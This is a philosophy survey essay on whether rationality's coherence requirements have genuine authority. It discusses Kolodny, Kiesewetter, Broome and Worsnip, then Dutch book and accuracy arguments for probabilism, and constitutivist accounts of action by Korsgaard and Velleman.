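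Broome rejects both principles. Michael Bratman replied to the obsession case differently. He thinks the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself, and does not apply when someone is psychologically unable to change the attitude that causes the problem. A third reply is that Jo has a reason to intend to use the cleaver, but a tiny one that the reasons against murder easily outweigh. This reply faces Wodak's objection about the Mafia's code of silence, since it is hard to believe that Jo has even a tiny reason to pick up the cleaver to make her attitudes more coherent.

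Bratman's reply is only partly convincing. It explains why an obsessed Jo has no reason to intend to use the cleaver, but it also implies that she has no reason to be coherent, although she is as incoherent as ever. Someone who claims that there is *always* a reason to be coherent therefore cannot use this reply. They could keep the claim by rejecting the principles instead, but the principle about necessary means is difficult to give up. If you have a reason to visit a friend in hospital and can get there only by bus, you ordinarily have a reason to take the bus.

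### Kolodny's question

Niko Kolodny's *Why Be Rational?* (2005) argued that there is no general reason to comply with coherence requirements. On his view, the requirements do not themselves come with reasons that apply whenever the requirements do. Kolodny did not deny that coherence is often useful, since people who fail to take the means to their ends will usually achieve less.

Kolodny's first argument is from bootstrapping. He thought that at least some coherence requirements have narrow scope, because they should reflect how people can rationally move from one attitude to another. If there were always reasons to comply with those requirements, people could create reasons by forming crazy beliefs. For example, someone who came to believe that she ought to exterminate humanity would have a reason to intend to do it. Defenders of narrow scope often conclude from such cases that coherence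 requirements lack authority, while defenders of wide scope conclude that the requirements have wide scope. So the argument is only as strong as the case for narrow scope, unless Raz or Setiya is right that wide-scope requirements have the same problem.

Second, Kolodny asked what reason anyone could have to be coherent. Suppose that Maya would be miserable as a doctor and that, if she doesn't register tonight, she will end up in a career she loves. It may be good for her to be the kind of person who takes the means to her ends, but in this case her incoherence saves her from a serious mistake. Her reason to give up her plan is that medicine would make her miserable, and she would have that reason even if she had already registered for the exam.

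Kolodny's third argument concerns how people deliberate. If Maya decides to take the exam, it will normally be because the exam will get her into medical school, not because taking it would make her attitudes fit together. People likewise form beliefs because of evidence, not to match their other beliefs. A reason to be coherent would resemble a bribe for believing that the earth is flat. The bribe may make the belief worth having, but it doesn't bear on whether the belief is correct. Many philosophers call such considerations reasons of the wrong kind and deny that they are reasons for belief. Most of those who accept them as reasons agree that they don't affect whether the belief is rational.

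If Kolodny is right, he still has to explain why it seems to Maya that she has to do something about the exam. He answers with the transparency account, which says that for rationality to require an attitude of you is for you to believe that you have conclusive reason to have it. If Maya believes that she has conclusive reason to take the exam, it will seem to her that she really ought to. The pressure she feels is the apparent pressure of the reasons she takes herself to have, and if her belief is false, there is no real pressure. Foot had suggested that people can feel bound by morality without being bound in any special sense, and Kolodny's account explains more precisely how this could happen with rationality.

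The explanation works best for the person who is being irrational. In *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* (2009), Jason Bridges argued that it fails to explain why rationality seems normative. Maya's friends also criticize her, and they needn't believe she has any reason to take the exam. Her belief that she has a reason explains why she feels pressure, but not why they consider her incoherence a serious fault.

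The transparency account also has trouble with Maya's original case. She intends to go to medical school, but she need not believe that she has conclusive reason to go, since she may think that law school would be just as good. Then she need not believe that she has conclusive reason to take the exam either, so the account does not imply that she is irrational, even though her attitudes still seem to clash.

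A rival account appeals to Parfit's apparent reasons. In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality* (2009), Way asks whether rationality is normative in the way morality and prudence are, and etiquette and freemasonry are not. He thinks rationality seems not to be normative in this way on the transparency account, but that the apparent reasons account does better. The apparent reasons account explains rational requirements by claims of the form "if your beliefs were true, you would have conclusive reason to do this". An error theorist about reasons has to deny all such claims, so they are normative in an interesting sense. Kiesewetter objects that this sense is merely technical. In Parfit's snake example, you would have a reason to run if your belief were true, but that doesn't show that anything actually counts in favour of running. The account also doesn't obviously cover Jo, because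 even if she is right that a cleaver is the most violent weapon, she has no conclusive reason to use one.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Kiesewetter's book *The Normativity of Rationality* (2017) takes up the problem that Kolodny left. The problem comes down to a conflict between three claims, each of which seems plausible:

1. There are genuine requirements of rationality that forbid incoherence as such.
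2. There is always a reason to comply with a genuine requirement of rationality.
3. There is not always a reason to avoid incoherence as such.

Maya's case supports the claim that rationality forbids incoherence, because she seems irrational whatever her reasons are. Kolodny's arguments support the claim that there isn't always a reason to avoid incoherence. The remaining claim, that genuine rational requirements always come with reasons, is the least obvious. Kiesewetter defends it by arguing that when we call people irrational, we criticize them personally, and that such criticism is correct only if they had decisive reason not to do what they did.

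Kolodny rejects this link between requirements and reasons. He can still treat coherence requirements as standards that people meet or break, like the rules of chess, since formal normativity does not need reasons. But then it is unclear why calling someone irrational is a serious criticism, when saying that someone's hat breaks the rules of a treehouse is not. Treehouse rules and etiquette also exist because people adopted them, whereas the requirement that Maya breaks doesn't seem to depend on anyone adopting it. So Kolodny needs to explain what makes it a requirement at all, and why it belongs with the other coherence requirements.

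Broome, Nicholas Southwood and Worsnip instead think that coherence requirements are normative and that there is always a reason to avoid incoherence, so they need to answer Kolodny's arguments. Kiesewetter and Errol Lord deny that rationality forbids incoherence as such. They agree that incoherent people are typically irrational, but they explain this by the reasons for and against each attitude those people hold.

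### Reasons to be coherent

One way to show that coherence always matters is to derive its importance from something else that matters. Bratman appeals to self-governance, Christine Korsgaard to what it takes to be an agent, and Carl Mildenberger to being interpretable by other people. Each proposal has to show that the valuable thing always requires coherence and that there is always a reason to have that thing. Mildenberger's seems to fail on both points. Maya's friends can interpret her, since they can tell what is wrong with her, and a hostage planning an escape has good reason to be hard for the kidnappers to interpret. Other proposals have to pass the same two tests, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that none has clearly passed both.

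Broome raised objections to such derivations in 2007, although he is sympathetic to the idea that rationality is normative. He thinks rationality consists entirely in coherence, not in responding correctly to reasons. He argues that whether you are rational depends only on your mind, while your reasons depend partly on the world. Suppose Lois is about to eat fish that contains salmonella, and she has no way of knowing this. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, but Lois isn't irrational if she eats it. If Broome is right, nobody can answer Kolodny's question by defining rationality as doing what there is most reason to do. Broome needs some other ground for thinking there is reason to be rational, and since he has ruled out the known derivations, he can only hold that the reason is basic.

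In 2008 Southwood defended a basic reason to be coherent. On his view, the fact that rationality prohibits a combination of attitudes is itself a reason to avoid it, and nothing further explains why. Defenders of such a reason think the question "why be rational?" is misguided, and they compare it with "why should I do what is right?", which H. A. Prichard thought was misguided in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912). Prichard argued that telling someone that doing right will make them happy gives them a motive, but doesn't show that they have an obligation. He held that people see their obligations directly when they consider the situation carefully, and that no proof from something else is possible or needed.

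John Brunero objects that the reason to be coherent isn't self-evident in the way that Prichard took moral obligation to be. This seems right. If a child is drowning in front of you, you don't have to be told why that matters. Maya is obviously irrational, but it isn't obvious that anything counts in favour of her being coherent, apart from whatever is good about medical school or about giving it up. Jo is a clearer example. She would become coherent if she intended to use a cleaver, and it is hard to see anything good about that change. Kolodny adds that caring about coherence for its own sake seems fetishistic, since it means caring about how one's attitudes are arranged instead of what they are about.

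Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* (2021) defends the normativity of coherence while avoiding some of these problems. He thinks structural and substantive rationality are both genuine and neither reduces to the other. Coherence requirements have wide scope on his view, so substantive reasons usually determine which attitude to revise. The requirements give reasons that bear on how a person deliberates. When Maya thinks about her future, she has a reason to rule out "go to medical school and don't take the exam" and choose between the remaining options. She then considers only the merits of those options, such as whether she would enjoy being a doctor. This is a good reply to Kolodny's argument that people don't deliberate by asking what would be coherent, because a consideration can properly limit which options people weigh without being weighed itself.

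It is less clear that Worsnip has found a reason that depends on coherence itself. Maya should exclude the option of going without the exam, but the obvious explanation is that she believes the option isn't available. If she is right, planning on it is a waste of effort. If she is wrong and the school would admit her without the exam, she could lose a place by excluding the option, and it is harder to say what counts in favour of excluding it. Worsnip can reply that Maya has to deliberate from her own beliefs. But Kolodny agrees that someone who does so will exclude the option, and denies only that she always has a reason to. Kiesewetter and Marc-Kevin Daoust have published criticisms of Worsnip's defence.

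Daoust (2020) describes a more general difficulty in justifying consistency in belief. We sometimes say that a mistaken or unreasonable person is at least consistent, as if consistency were worth something by itself. Truth, knowledge or reasons may explain why people ought to have some consistent combinations of beliefs, but it has proved difficult to find a justification that covers all of them.

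An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates why. Ali believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly. If he also believes that he can fly, his beliefs are consistent, but he has another false belief. If he believes that he can't fly, his beliefs are inconsistent, but he is right about something that could keep him from jumping off a roof. Someone who cares about truth should want Ali to stop believing that he is Superman. If he won't, they should prefer him to be inconsistent. This suggests that coherence matters only together with other aims, such as believing what the evidence supports. Coherence may improve a set of well-supported beliefs and still be worth nothing to a person whose other beliefs are absurd. Similarly, coherent intentions help Maya if she has a good plan, but they make Jo more dangerous. If coherence matters only in this conditional way,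 Kolodny is right that there is no general reason to be coherent.

### Reducing incoherence to reasons

Kiesewetter and Lord try to explain why incoherence is irrational without claiming that coherence has any authority. On their view, a combination of attitudes is structurally irrational when it guarantees that the person has failed to respond correctly to their reasons. Suppose you believe both that it is raining and that it isn't. Your evidence can't sufficiently support both beliefs, so you hold at least one without sufficient evidence. An observer can therefore recognize that you are irrational without knowing which belief that is or anything about the weather.

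Akrasia works similarly. Suppose Maya believes that she ought to take the exam but doesn't intend to. If her evidence doesn't support that belief, she shouldn't have it. If it does, then on Kiesewetter's view she has decisive reason to take the exam and should intend to. Either way, she has made a mistake. Jo's case is easier still, because her mistake is her intention to kill Jay. The reduction implies that she is irrational without implying that she has any reason to use a cleaver.

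The reduction also removes Kolodny's question. If being rational means responding correctly to reasons, then asking for a reason to be rational is asking for a reason to do what there is reason to do. Any authority coherence seems to have would come from those reasons, not from its form. The dilemma about sources would then apply to the reasons themselves, and the norms of rationality would not be an example of authority without a substantive source.

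Broome's example of the contaminated fish looks like a counterexample, because Lois ignores a decisive reason without being irrational. Kiesewetter replies that rationality concerns only *available* reasons, those a person's evidence provides. He also holds that there are no other reasons, so the salmonella gives Lois no reason until she has some evidence of it.

This still leaves Broome's idea that rationality depends only on the mind. Suppose that you see a glass on a table while someone with exactly the same experiences is hallucinating one. Your evidence includes the fact that there is a glass on the table, but theirs doesn't. Kiesewetter suggests that the way things appear gives the deceived person an equally strong reason for the same beliefs. A reviewer of *The Normativity of Rationality* in *Mind* doubts this, because the fact that there is a glass on the table makes it certain that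 something is on the table, whereas the fact that there appears to be one presumably makes it slightly less than certain. The reviewer recommends that Kiesewetter give up the idea that rationality depends only on the mind. This is reasonable because the reduction doesn't need that idea, but it means accepting that two people with identical experiences could differ in how rational they are.

### An optional trip to the supermarket

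The hardest case for the reduction is one in which each attitude is acceptable on its own. Suppose you could go to the supermarket today or tomorrow, and your reasons permit either. Your evidence shows that you can get there today only by getting on your bike now. You intend to go today and believe that this requires getting on your bike now, but you don't intend to get on it. Your reasons permit you to intend the trip, and your belief fits your evidence. Since you don't have to go today, your reasons also permit you not to intend to get on your bike. You haven't failed to respond to any reason, but your attitudes still seem irrational in combination.

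Kolodny (2011) and Lord both suggest that forming an intention can change your reasons. On their view, your reasons permitted you to leave your bike in the hall before you decided to go today. Now that you have decided, you have decisive reason to get on it, so you are making a mistake if you don't intend to. This looks like bootstrapping. One could limit it by saying that an intention gives reasons for the means only if there was already sufficient reason for the end, so that Jo still gets no reason to use a cleaver. But even the limited claim seems too strong, because you are still free to decide to go tomorrow instead, and it is odd that you would already have decisive reason to get on your bike. If the intention gives you only a reason to get on your bike or change your mind, it no longer explains why not intending to get on your bike is a mistake.

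Kiesewetter argues that you typically have decisive reason to decide between getting on your bike and giving up the trip, because otherwise you risk wasting effort. You might write a shopping list, turn down an invitation, or deliberate about what to buy, all for a trip you aren't going to make. This explanation draws on Bratman's work on planning and does not rely on intentions creating reasons for the means. It fits ordinary experience well, since half-abandoned plans do take up time and attention.

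But it makes the irrationality depend on the risk of waste. Suppose you do nothing else about the supermarket today, such as writing a list or turning anyone down. If there is no risk of waste, you have no decisive reason to settle the matter. Kiesewetter accepts that means-end incoherence is sometimes not irrational, so he could say that this is one of those cases. His opponents will reply that your attitudes clash just as much as they would if you were writing a list, and that wasted effort is a bad effect of the irrationality rather than what makes you irrational.

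A similar problem arises for beliefs if the same evidence can permit two different attitudes to a proposition, because someone might combine attitudes that are each permissible but don't fit together. One reply is that evidence never permits more than one attitude to a proposition. That would protect the reduction for beliefs, but it doesn't help with the supermarket case, since it is hard to deny that people often have sufficient reason to do either of two things.

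Even where the guarantee holds, the *Mind* reviewer questions whether it explains why incoherent people are irrational. Suppose someone has a set of beliefs which, if justified, entail that she ought to resign from her job. The entailment is so obscure that no one has noticed it, and she doesn't intend to resign. Her attitudes guarantee that she has made a mistake somewhere, but she doesn't seem irrational in the way Maya is. Kiesewetter could require the guarantee to be obvious. But he needed two chapters to argue that ordinary kinds of incoherence guarantee a failure to respond to reasons, so the guarantee isn't obvious in those cases either, even though the clash between Maya's attitudes is.

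The reviewer also sees a tension in saying that people are irrational partly because they are incoherent, if rationality doesn't forbid incoherence. We can criticize Maya without identifying any single attitude as faulty, so we seem to be criticizing the combination. Kiesewetter links criticism to decisive reasons, which suggests that there are decisive reasons against the combination, and that is what he set out to deny. The reviewer suggests that he could give up the idea that incoherence makes people irrational. Incoherence would then be a sign that something has probably gone wrong, just as a bank balance that doesn't add up is a sign of an error in one of the entries.

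This would also give Kiesewetter a simple answer about the person in the chair. None of the entries is wrong, so there is nothing to criticize. Anyone who thinks the combination is irrational even when it does no harm will find that hard to accept, but they then have to say what counts in favour of avoiding it. They can't point to the shopping, which can wait until tomorrow, or to wasted effort, because there isn't any.

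## Degrees of belief that break the laws of probability

Incoherent degrees of belief never seem harmless, unlike the half-planned trip to the supermarket, which is hard to criticize because its incoherence does no harm. Mathematicians have proved that every incoherent combination of degrees of belief corresponds to a set of bets that is certain to lose money, and that some other combination would be more accurate whatever the facts are. If a proof like this gave everyone a reason to be coherent, whatever their beliefs were about, then at least one norm might get its authority from its form.

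A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is certainty. Under the laws of probability, no credence is below 0, a logical truth has credence 1, and if two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each. Suppose Ines has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.5 that it won't. "It will rain or it won't" is a logical truth, and its two halves can't both be true, so her two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.1. Credences that obey these laws are probabilistically coherent, and probabilism is the view that rationality requires credences to be coherent. The requirement is formal in the narrow sense, since Ines's credences would have the same fault if they were about an election.

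### A loss of ten cents

Frank Ramsey mentioned the betting argument in passing in *Truth and Probability* (1926), and Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The argument assumes that Ines's credences determine which prices she should find fair. Since her credence in rain is 0.6, she should be willing to pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and she should also pay up to $0.50 for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both at those prices, she spends $1.10 and gets back $1, so she loses $0.10 whatever the weather. If her credences added up to less than 1, a bookmaker could make a certain profit by buying the tickets from her instead.

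The Dutch book theorem generalizes this example. Whenever someone's betting prices break the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss to one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* stresses that the argument also needs a converse theorem. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved in 1955 that if the prices obey the laws, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Without this result, people whose prices obey the laws might be just as open to a guaranteed loss as Ines.

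Both theorems are about prices. To conclude anything about what Ines ought to believe, we have to assume, in addition to the mathematics, that her credences should set her prices and that it is bad to be open to a guaranteed loss of money.

The premise about loss is weaker than it looks. If Ines considers $0.60 and $0.50 fair prices, she should be equally willing to sell the two tickets, which would bring in $1.10 and cost her only $1. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and it suggests that incoherence makes guaranteed gains as possible as guaranteed losses. He answers by assuming that people also accept bets that look better than fair. Coherent people can then make guaranteed gains too, whenever someone offers them a bargain, but only incoherent people will accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

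Even so, Ines can refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who wanted to exploit her would have to know her credences. This remote danger gives her at most a small reason to change her mind about the weather. The reason also depends on her wanting money, so it is the kind Foot allowed. If someone offered her a prize for staying incoherent, she would have the same kind of reason to do so.

### The same thing at two prices

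Many defenders of the argument reply that the bets only expose a fault that was already there. Ines's two tickets together are certain to pay exactly $1. She would presumably value a certain dollar at $1, yet she values the tickets at a total of $1.10 when she considers them one at a time. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he thought absurd. Brad Armendt calls this "divided-mind" inconsistency. On this reading, Ines is inconsistent even if she never meets a bookmaker, and the ten cents only measure the gap between her two valuations.

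This reading is an improvement, since a merely possible loss seems the wrong sort of thing to make anyone irrational. It also seems to restore a purely formal ground, because inconsistency is a matter of form. But Ines's credences are inconsistent in this way only given assumptions about what she values. For example, someone who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus home might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, because they don't want to risk having to walk. They can rationally value the two bets together at less than the sum of their separate values.

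In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), David Christensen tried to remove the practical element from these arguments by assuming only that credences justify regarding certain bets as fair, whether or not the person would take them. He later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who care only about money and value each dollar equally, and argued that if incoherent credences are defective in them, the same credences are defective in everyone. An objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the defect in a simple agent lies in the combination of credences and preferences, so the same credences need not be defective in someone with other preferences.

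Brian Hedden (2013) found a further problem. If Ines buys the rain ticket for $0.60, she gains $0.40 if it rains and loses $0.60 if it doesn't. The standard calculation multiplies the gain by 0.6 and the loss by 0.4, and the results cancel out, so the price counts as fair. But Ines's credence that it will stay dry is 0.5, not 0.4. With her actual credences, the possible gain counts for $0.24 and the possible loss for $0.30, so she should refuse the ticket. Her fair prices would be about $0.545 for this ticket and about $0.455 for the other, which add up to exactly $1, so the bookmaker can't profit from her. The standard calculation produces a Dutch book only because it assumes that credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which is the requirement Ines breaks.

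Ramsey's defenders could answer that this makes things worse for Ines. If she treats the ticket's price as a certain cost and multiplies only the $1 prize by her credence, $0.60 is the fair price again, so the value she puts on a single ticket depends on how she calculates it. This seems right, so they can still charge her with inconsistency without relying on the ten-cent loss.

But it is still a charge of incoherence, so Kolodny's question about what reason anyone has to be coherent applies to it. If Ines should have consistent valuations because she will get more of what she wants, the reason comes from her desires. If she should have them simply because inconsistency is bad, the argument assumes what it was supposed to prove. The charge also doesn't fit every case. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has a proof may be only fairly confident that it is true. If the laws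 of probability assign credence 1 to every necessary truth, this person breaks them, but they needn't value anything in two ways, and it would be odd to tell them to be certain.

Money-pump arguments about preferences have the same pattern. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A might pay a little for each swap and end up with the option they started with, but less money. The loss matters only if money does. If it merely exposes an inconsistency in their preferences, one can still ask what reason they have to avoid being inconsistent.

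### Being wrong by less

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), Joyce argued that practical considerations are the wrong basis for a norm of belief, and he used accuracy instead of money. The ideal credence is 1 in a true claim and 0 in a false one, and credences are more accurate the closer they are to these values. The Brier score, a common measure of this distance, is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and its ideal value, so lower scores are better.

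If it rains, Ines's credence in rain is off by 0.4 and her credence in no rain is off by 0.5, so her score is 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41. If it doesn't rain, her score is 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. The table compares her with three coherent people.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
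| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

Credences of 0.55 and 0.45 are more accurate than Ines's whatever the weather, so they dominate hers. A graph with credence in rain on one axis and credence in no rain on the other shows why. The ideal point is (1, 0) if it rains and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and the coherent pairs lie on the straight line between these two points. Ines's pair lies off the line, and moving it to the nearest point on the line brings it closer to both ends.

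De Finetti proved an early version of the general theorem, and others have extended it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives a version that covers every continuous, "strictly proper" measure of accuracy. On any such measure, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent set that dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. A measure is strictly proper if anyone with coherent credences expects them to be more accurate, by that measure, than any others.

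The choice of measure matters. If we add up the differences without squaring them, Ines and someone with credences of 0.55 and 0.45 both score 0.9 if it rains and 1.1 if it doesn't, and no credences dominate hers. But there is a good reason to reject this measure. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain would expect an error of 0.48 on that claim, but only 0.4 if they became certain of rain. It would be strange if everyone who thought rain slightly more likely than not had to become certain of it to be as accurate as they could expect to be. Joyce later defended strict propriety by arguing that for any coherent credences, some body of evidence makes them the only rational response. Hájek criticized this argument, and Richard Pettigrew defended it in 2016. Joyce's argument may be sound, but it relies on a view about which credences evidence can support.

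To conclude that Ines ought to change her credences, we must also assume that accuracy is worth having and that nobody should choose an option when another is certain to be better. Many defenders accept veritism, the view that accuracy is the only fundamental source of value for beliefs. Accuracy is a more plausible source of reasons than money, since Ines's credences are supposed to represent the weather whether or not she bets on it. One could even argue that being answerable to the truth is part of what it is to have beliefs, though the theorem doesn't establish this.

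The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example that shows how much coherence depends on accuracy in this argument. A mind-reader controls whether a certain claim is true. If your credences are exactly 0.8 in the claim and 0.1 in its negation, he will make it true, and you will score 0.05, which is very good because lower scores are better. For any other credences, he will make the claim false if your credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise. Credences of 0.85 and 0.15 dominate the incoherent pair, but if you adopt them, he will make the claim false and you will score 1.445.

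Joyce and Pettigrew both accept that only the incoherent credences are rational in this case. They restrict the rule against dominated options to cases in which your choice doesn't affect what is true. That is a reasonable response for people who value accuracy, but it implies that coherence has no authority when it doesn't serve accuracy. Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein keep the rule for credences even here, because they think beliefs are supposed to fit the world instead of changing it. Their view keeps the coherence requirement by adding a premise about how people should respond to the value of accuracy, and that premise doesn't follow from the laws of probability.

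The theorem also doesn't give Ines a reason to adopt a set of credences merely because it is coherent. If it rains, someone with coherent credences of 0.1 and 0.9 scores 1.62, far worse than her 0.41. In *How Does Coherence Matter?* (2007), Kolodny objected that coherence may as easily lead people away from the truth as towards it. The accuracy argument doesn't refute this. It shows that Ines could have been certain of a better score, which is a reason against her credences, but it doesn't show that a coherent set of wild guesses has any merit.

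### When the evidence leaves a choice

Accuracy can also seem to conflict with evidence. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson (2012) imagine that you know a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads. Your credence is 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Some other pairs of credences are more accurate than yours however the coin lands, but none of them assigns 0.7 to heads. If you kept 0.7 for heads and lowered your credence in tails, you would be more accurate if the coin landed heads but less accurate if it landed tails. So you could get the guaranteed improvement only by giving up the credence in heads that your evidence clearly supports.

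A coin with a 0.7 chance of heads has a 0.3 chance of tails, so your mistake is believing to degree 0.6 that it will land tails. But this explanation relies on evidence about chances, not on the guaranteed gain in accuracy. Joyce and Pettigrew have argued that the value of accuracy can explain why people should follow such evidence, and Christopher Meacham has challenged their arguments.

It is doubtful that evidence can explain what is wrong with all incoherent credences, though the attempt to reduce coherence to reasons would suggest that it can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Julia Staffel, describes a problem case. Suppose your evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in a claim, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in its negation. If you have credence 0.61 in the claim and 0.4 in the negation, your evidence permits each credence, but they add up to 1.01. You can therefore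 respond acceptably to the evidence about each claim and still be incoherent, so coherence doesn't follow from a norm that applies to credences one at a time.

The reply that evidence never permits more than one attitude is hard to believe here, because ordinary evidence about the weather is rarely precise enough to rule out 0.6 in favour of 0.61. A more plausible reply is that when the evidence doesn't support a single number, people should have an imprecise credence that covers the whole range. Your mistake would then be having a precise credence at all. This explains why you are irrational, but it implies that a coherent person with credences of 0.61 and 0.39 makes the same mistake. Lord instead extends his suggestion about intentions to credences, so that adopting one credence can change which others you have reason to adopt. That is hard to accept, because settling on 0.61 doesn't give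 you further evidence about the weather.

It seems more natural to say that evidence permits pairs of credences. It permits 0.6 with 0.4 and 0.61 with 0.39, but not a mix such as 0.6 with 0.39. This gives the right result, but only by making coherence a condition on what evidence can permit, rather than deriving it from the evidence.

The accuracy argument still applies to you, since credences of 0.605 and 0.395 would improve your score by 0.00005 whether the claim is true or false. But if your evidence permits only 0.6 and 0.61 for the claim, you can't get this improvement without going against your evidence. Moving to either permitted pair would make you more accurate in one case and less accurate in the other.

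## The rules of chess and the rules of agency

Tomas is learning chess and asks his grandmother why bishops have to move diagonally. She can tell him that this is what makes a piece a bishop, and that sliding one straight up the board is not a chess move. But Tomas may also ask why he should follow the rule, and the rules of chess don't give him a reason to. He has a reason to follow them only if he has a reason to play, perhaps because he enjoys it or because his grandmother does, and if he has none, he can stop playing.

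Constitutivists think that action has rules, as chess does, but that nobody can stop acting the way they can stop playing chess. They hold that norms get their authority from what is constitutive of action or agency. One premise of the accuracy argument is that accuracy is worth having. A constitutivist could defend it by saying that a state of mind that didn't aim at truth wouldn't be a belief, so nobody who has beliefs can treat accuracy as optional. Constitutivists about action make a similar claim about everything people do.

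Grounding norms in the nature of action is attractive because it could end a regress, as Silverstein (2015) explains in *The Shmagency Question*. People usually justify one norm by citing another, and then one can ask for a reason to follow the second. A norm that applied to people simply because they act would not need this backing. Its authority would also have a formal source, since it would depend on what action is and not on any particular value or desire.

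### Acting as one person

A constitutive standard is one that you must be subject to in order to count as engaging in an activity at all. Christine Korsgaard's example is building a house. As Kahn explains in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, she thinks that nobody can try to build a house without trying to build something that can provide shelter. A builder can still do this badly. If the roof leaks, the house is a bad one, and the builder can't reply that he never aimed to keep out the rain. Constitutivists need to allow for failures like this, because if only flawless actions counted as actions, nobody could act badly and the standard would be useless for criticizing anyone.

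Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution* (2009) applies this idea to action. If Tomas's arm jerks and knocks over the board, the movement has a cause in his body, but he didn't do it. Something is his action only if Tomas himself causes it, and not just some force in him. Korsgaard derives two principles from this.

One is Kant's hypothetical imperative, which requires anyone who wills an end to will the means. On Korsgaard's account, to will an end is to make yourself the cause of it, and you can cause it only through some means. Someone who does nothing about the means therefore wishes for the end without willing it, as Finlay's view implies about Maya.

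The other is the categorical imperative, which requires people to act only on principles that they can will as universal laws. Suppose Tomas acts on each impulse as it comes. He eats a biscuit because he feels like it, without committing himself to anything about similar cases. Korsgaard thinks that nothing would then distinguish Tomas from whichever impulse he was acting on, and that he would be "a mere heap" of impulses. To be the one who decides, he has to act on a principle that he takes to cover other cases too. He can revise the principle if he finds a good reason to, but not merely because he has a new impulse.

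Korsgaard's *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999) connected this idea to Plato's comparison between a person and a city. A city acts only when its citizens decide something through their constitution. If a few of them seize the treasury, the city hasn't acted. Similarly, a person's action is good when they deliberate about it and choose it in a way that unifies them.

Even if this is right, a universal principle need not be a moral one. "Whenever I can profit from a lie, I will lie" covers every relevant case, and it could unify Tomas over time just as well as a principle of honesty could. Korsgaard answers that reasons are public, so Tomas can't treat his own interests as reasons while giving no weight to the interests of the people he deceives. This further claim about reasons is much more controversial than the claim that action requires some unity. Kahn also argues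 that two of Korsgaard's arguments fail to show that people act wrongly when they let something other than their own reason govern them.

### Acting so as to make sense

J. David Velleman thinks that action aims at self-understanding. His *How We Get Along* (2009) begins with someone who is crying uncontrollably, regains control, and then settles down to have a good cry. In *Responses to Critics* (2014), Velleman explains that at first the tears simply come, but then the person becomes aware of their grief and sees crying as something that makes sense to do. If they couldn't think of anything to cry about, they would wonder why they were crying and the tears would taper off. Because they do understand it, they carry on, and the crying is now something they are doing. Grief is still their main motive. The drive towards self-understanding is a second-order motive, which affects how people act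 on their other motives.

Velleman uses this drive to explain why people know what they are doing when they act, and how they can choose between alternatives, commit themselves in advance and act for reasons. He also thinks it provides a standard for every action, because an action aims at making sense whatever else the person wants from it, just as a belief aims at truth whatever it is about. People still need some other motive for doing something, and they aim to do it only if it makes sense, so they don't have to look for intelligible things to do.

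Phil Clark objected that this account doesn't provide a single standard for everyone. When he makes shrimp Alfredo, he could aim to understand only that behaviour, without a general aim of understanding whatever he does. Likewise, someone looking for their keys aims to find their keys, not to find whatever they look for. Velleman replied that people need the general aim when they choose between alternatives. If Clark is deciding whether to cook or go out, an aim that concerns only shrimp Alfredo can't guide his choice.

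The reply works if self-understanding guides such choices, but this is the more doubtful claim. Velleman cites experiments in which psychologists induced people to say things they then came to believe, or to ascribe to themselves emotions they then showed. These experiments are evidence that people tend to bring their conduct into line with their picture of themselves, but they don't show that behaviour needs this tendency to be action.

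Velleman claims less for morality than Korsgaard does. He describes practical reasoning as "pro-moral", meaning that it gives people rational grounds for being moral but doesn't guarantee that they must be. This caution is sensible because a lifelong bully might find it easier to make sense of bullying someone again than of suddenly being kind.

### From a constitutive standard to a reason

Suppose that action has some constitutive standard S, which could be unity, self-understanding or something else. To show that S has authority, a constitutivist needs an argument like this:

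1. S is constitutive of action, so nobody counts as acting unless they are trying, at least to some degree, to meet S.
2. Everything a person does is therefore better or worse, as an action, depending on how well it meets S.
3. Nobody can decide what to do without being an agent, so S applies to everyone who is deciding what to do.
4. If S applies to everyone who is deciding what to do, they have reason to do what meets S.
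5. S therefore has authority, and doesn't get it from any other norm, value or desire.

Chess also has a constitutive standard for better and worse moves. When Sarasdat's tournament hall was on fire, sacrificing her bishop was an excellent chess move, but that gave her no reason to stay and make it. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, points out a similar gap between an action's being good as an exercise of agency and a person's having reason to do it. To close it, constitutivists have to show that agency is inescapable in a way that chess isn't, and that this affects what people have reason to do.

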